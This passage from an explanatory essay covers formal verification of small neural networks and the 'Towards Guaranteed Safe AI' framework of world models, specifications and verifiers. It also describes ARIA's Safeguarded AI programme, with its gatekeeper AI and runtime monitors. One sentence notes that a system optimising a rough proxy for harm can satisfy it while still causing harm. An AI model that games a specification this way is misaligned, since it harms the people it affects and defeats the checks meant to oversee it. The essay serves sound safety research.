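The network that was most accurate on ordinary images was also the most easily misled by five changed pixels, although its average excludes 17 counts that timed out. Hashing was not really necessary for these results, because the failures are common. Checking 10,000 random alterations would quickly measure a 13 percent failure rate to within a percentage point.

Baluta and colleagues also give every input the same weight. A car encounters some scenes far more often than others, so a useful failure probability would need weighted counting, which the paper leaves to future work. The networks are also tiny compared with those in cars, which typically have millions of parameters. Research on the approach continues, for example in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025).

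### Guaranteed safe AI

The idea of a certificate returned on a larger scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple and Joar Skalse wrote with 15 others, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and FLI's co-founder Max Tegmark. They argue that tests alone cannot show that a powerful AI system is safe, and they ask for a guarantee with numbers attached. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
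- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, with no guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. Probabilistic inference that becomes exact only if it runs forever is at level 6, and the authors want level 8 or higher. Ermon made much the same objection to Markov chains in 2015. A sound upper limit on the probability of failure is at level 9. WISH comes close to that level when every query finishes, but its bound has a small chance of being wrong.

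In the self-driving car example, the specification is a ranked set of rules, such as avoiding collisions and obeying traffic law. The world model covers the car, other road users, the weather and the time of day. Engineers would write some of it and learn the rest from data. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system with fewer rules and weaker assumptions takes over, because a car cannot simply switch itself off on a motorway.

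This directly addresses the black ice problem if a monitor can detect the ice. A sensor that detects wheel slip could trigger the backup, but by then the car may not have enough room to stop.

Dalrymple and colleagues' first reply to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For a car that takes ten steps a second and a model that is wrong once in a million steps, this bound is 96.5 percent for an hour of driving. A risk of one in a million per hour would require ε to be below 3 in 100 billion. The value of ε has to come from data or expert judgement rather than from the verifier, and no fleet could collect enough data to confirm such a small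 value directly.

They also argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must itself have an accurate model of the world, so accurate models are possible. That may be true, but people can't inspect a model inside a neural network, and the paper concedes that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when the model has to include human behaviour. Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so a regulator can challenge them. This seems the strongest of the three replies, although it makes the guarantee easier to criticise without making it more likely to be true.

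Modelling people is also difficult. The paper suggests that the model could allow each person a set of behaviours, and the verifier would have to prove safety for all of them. If that set includes a sudden swerve by any neighbouring car at any time, the only provably safe plan may be never to drive beside another car. If the set leaves out the swerve, the proof does not cover the case that matters. Choosing the set requires the same kind of judgement as choosing a probability.

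Specifications are also hard to write. "Harm" has no agreed formal definition, and a system that optimises strongly for a rough substitute can satisfy it while still causing harm. Driving is one of the easier cases because engineers can define a collision for the whole car without first defining what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

Dalrymple set up the main public test of these ideas, the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the original plan, which was to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning, and to test a "gatekeeper" AI that checks other systems in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. The programme changed course in November 2025 because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected,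 according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the machine learning part as cancelled.

The £18 million funded mathematical tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, in the expectation that general-purpose AI systems would be able to use them. ARIA's updated *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* (2026) says that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient. ARIA reports that the programme's applications have moved towards cybersecurity and that Dalrymple has become a technical adviser.

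Cybersecurity suits the method better than driving does. The rules of a programming language define exactly what a program does, so the world model can be nearly complete, and a proof about the model is close to a proof about the running program. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out.
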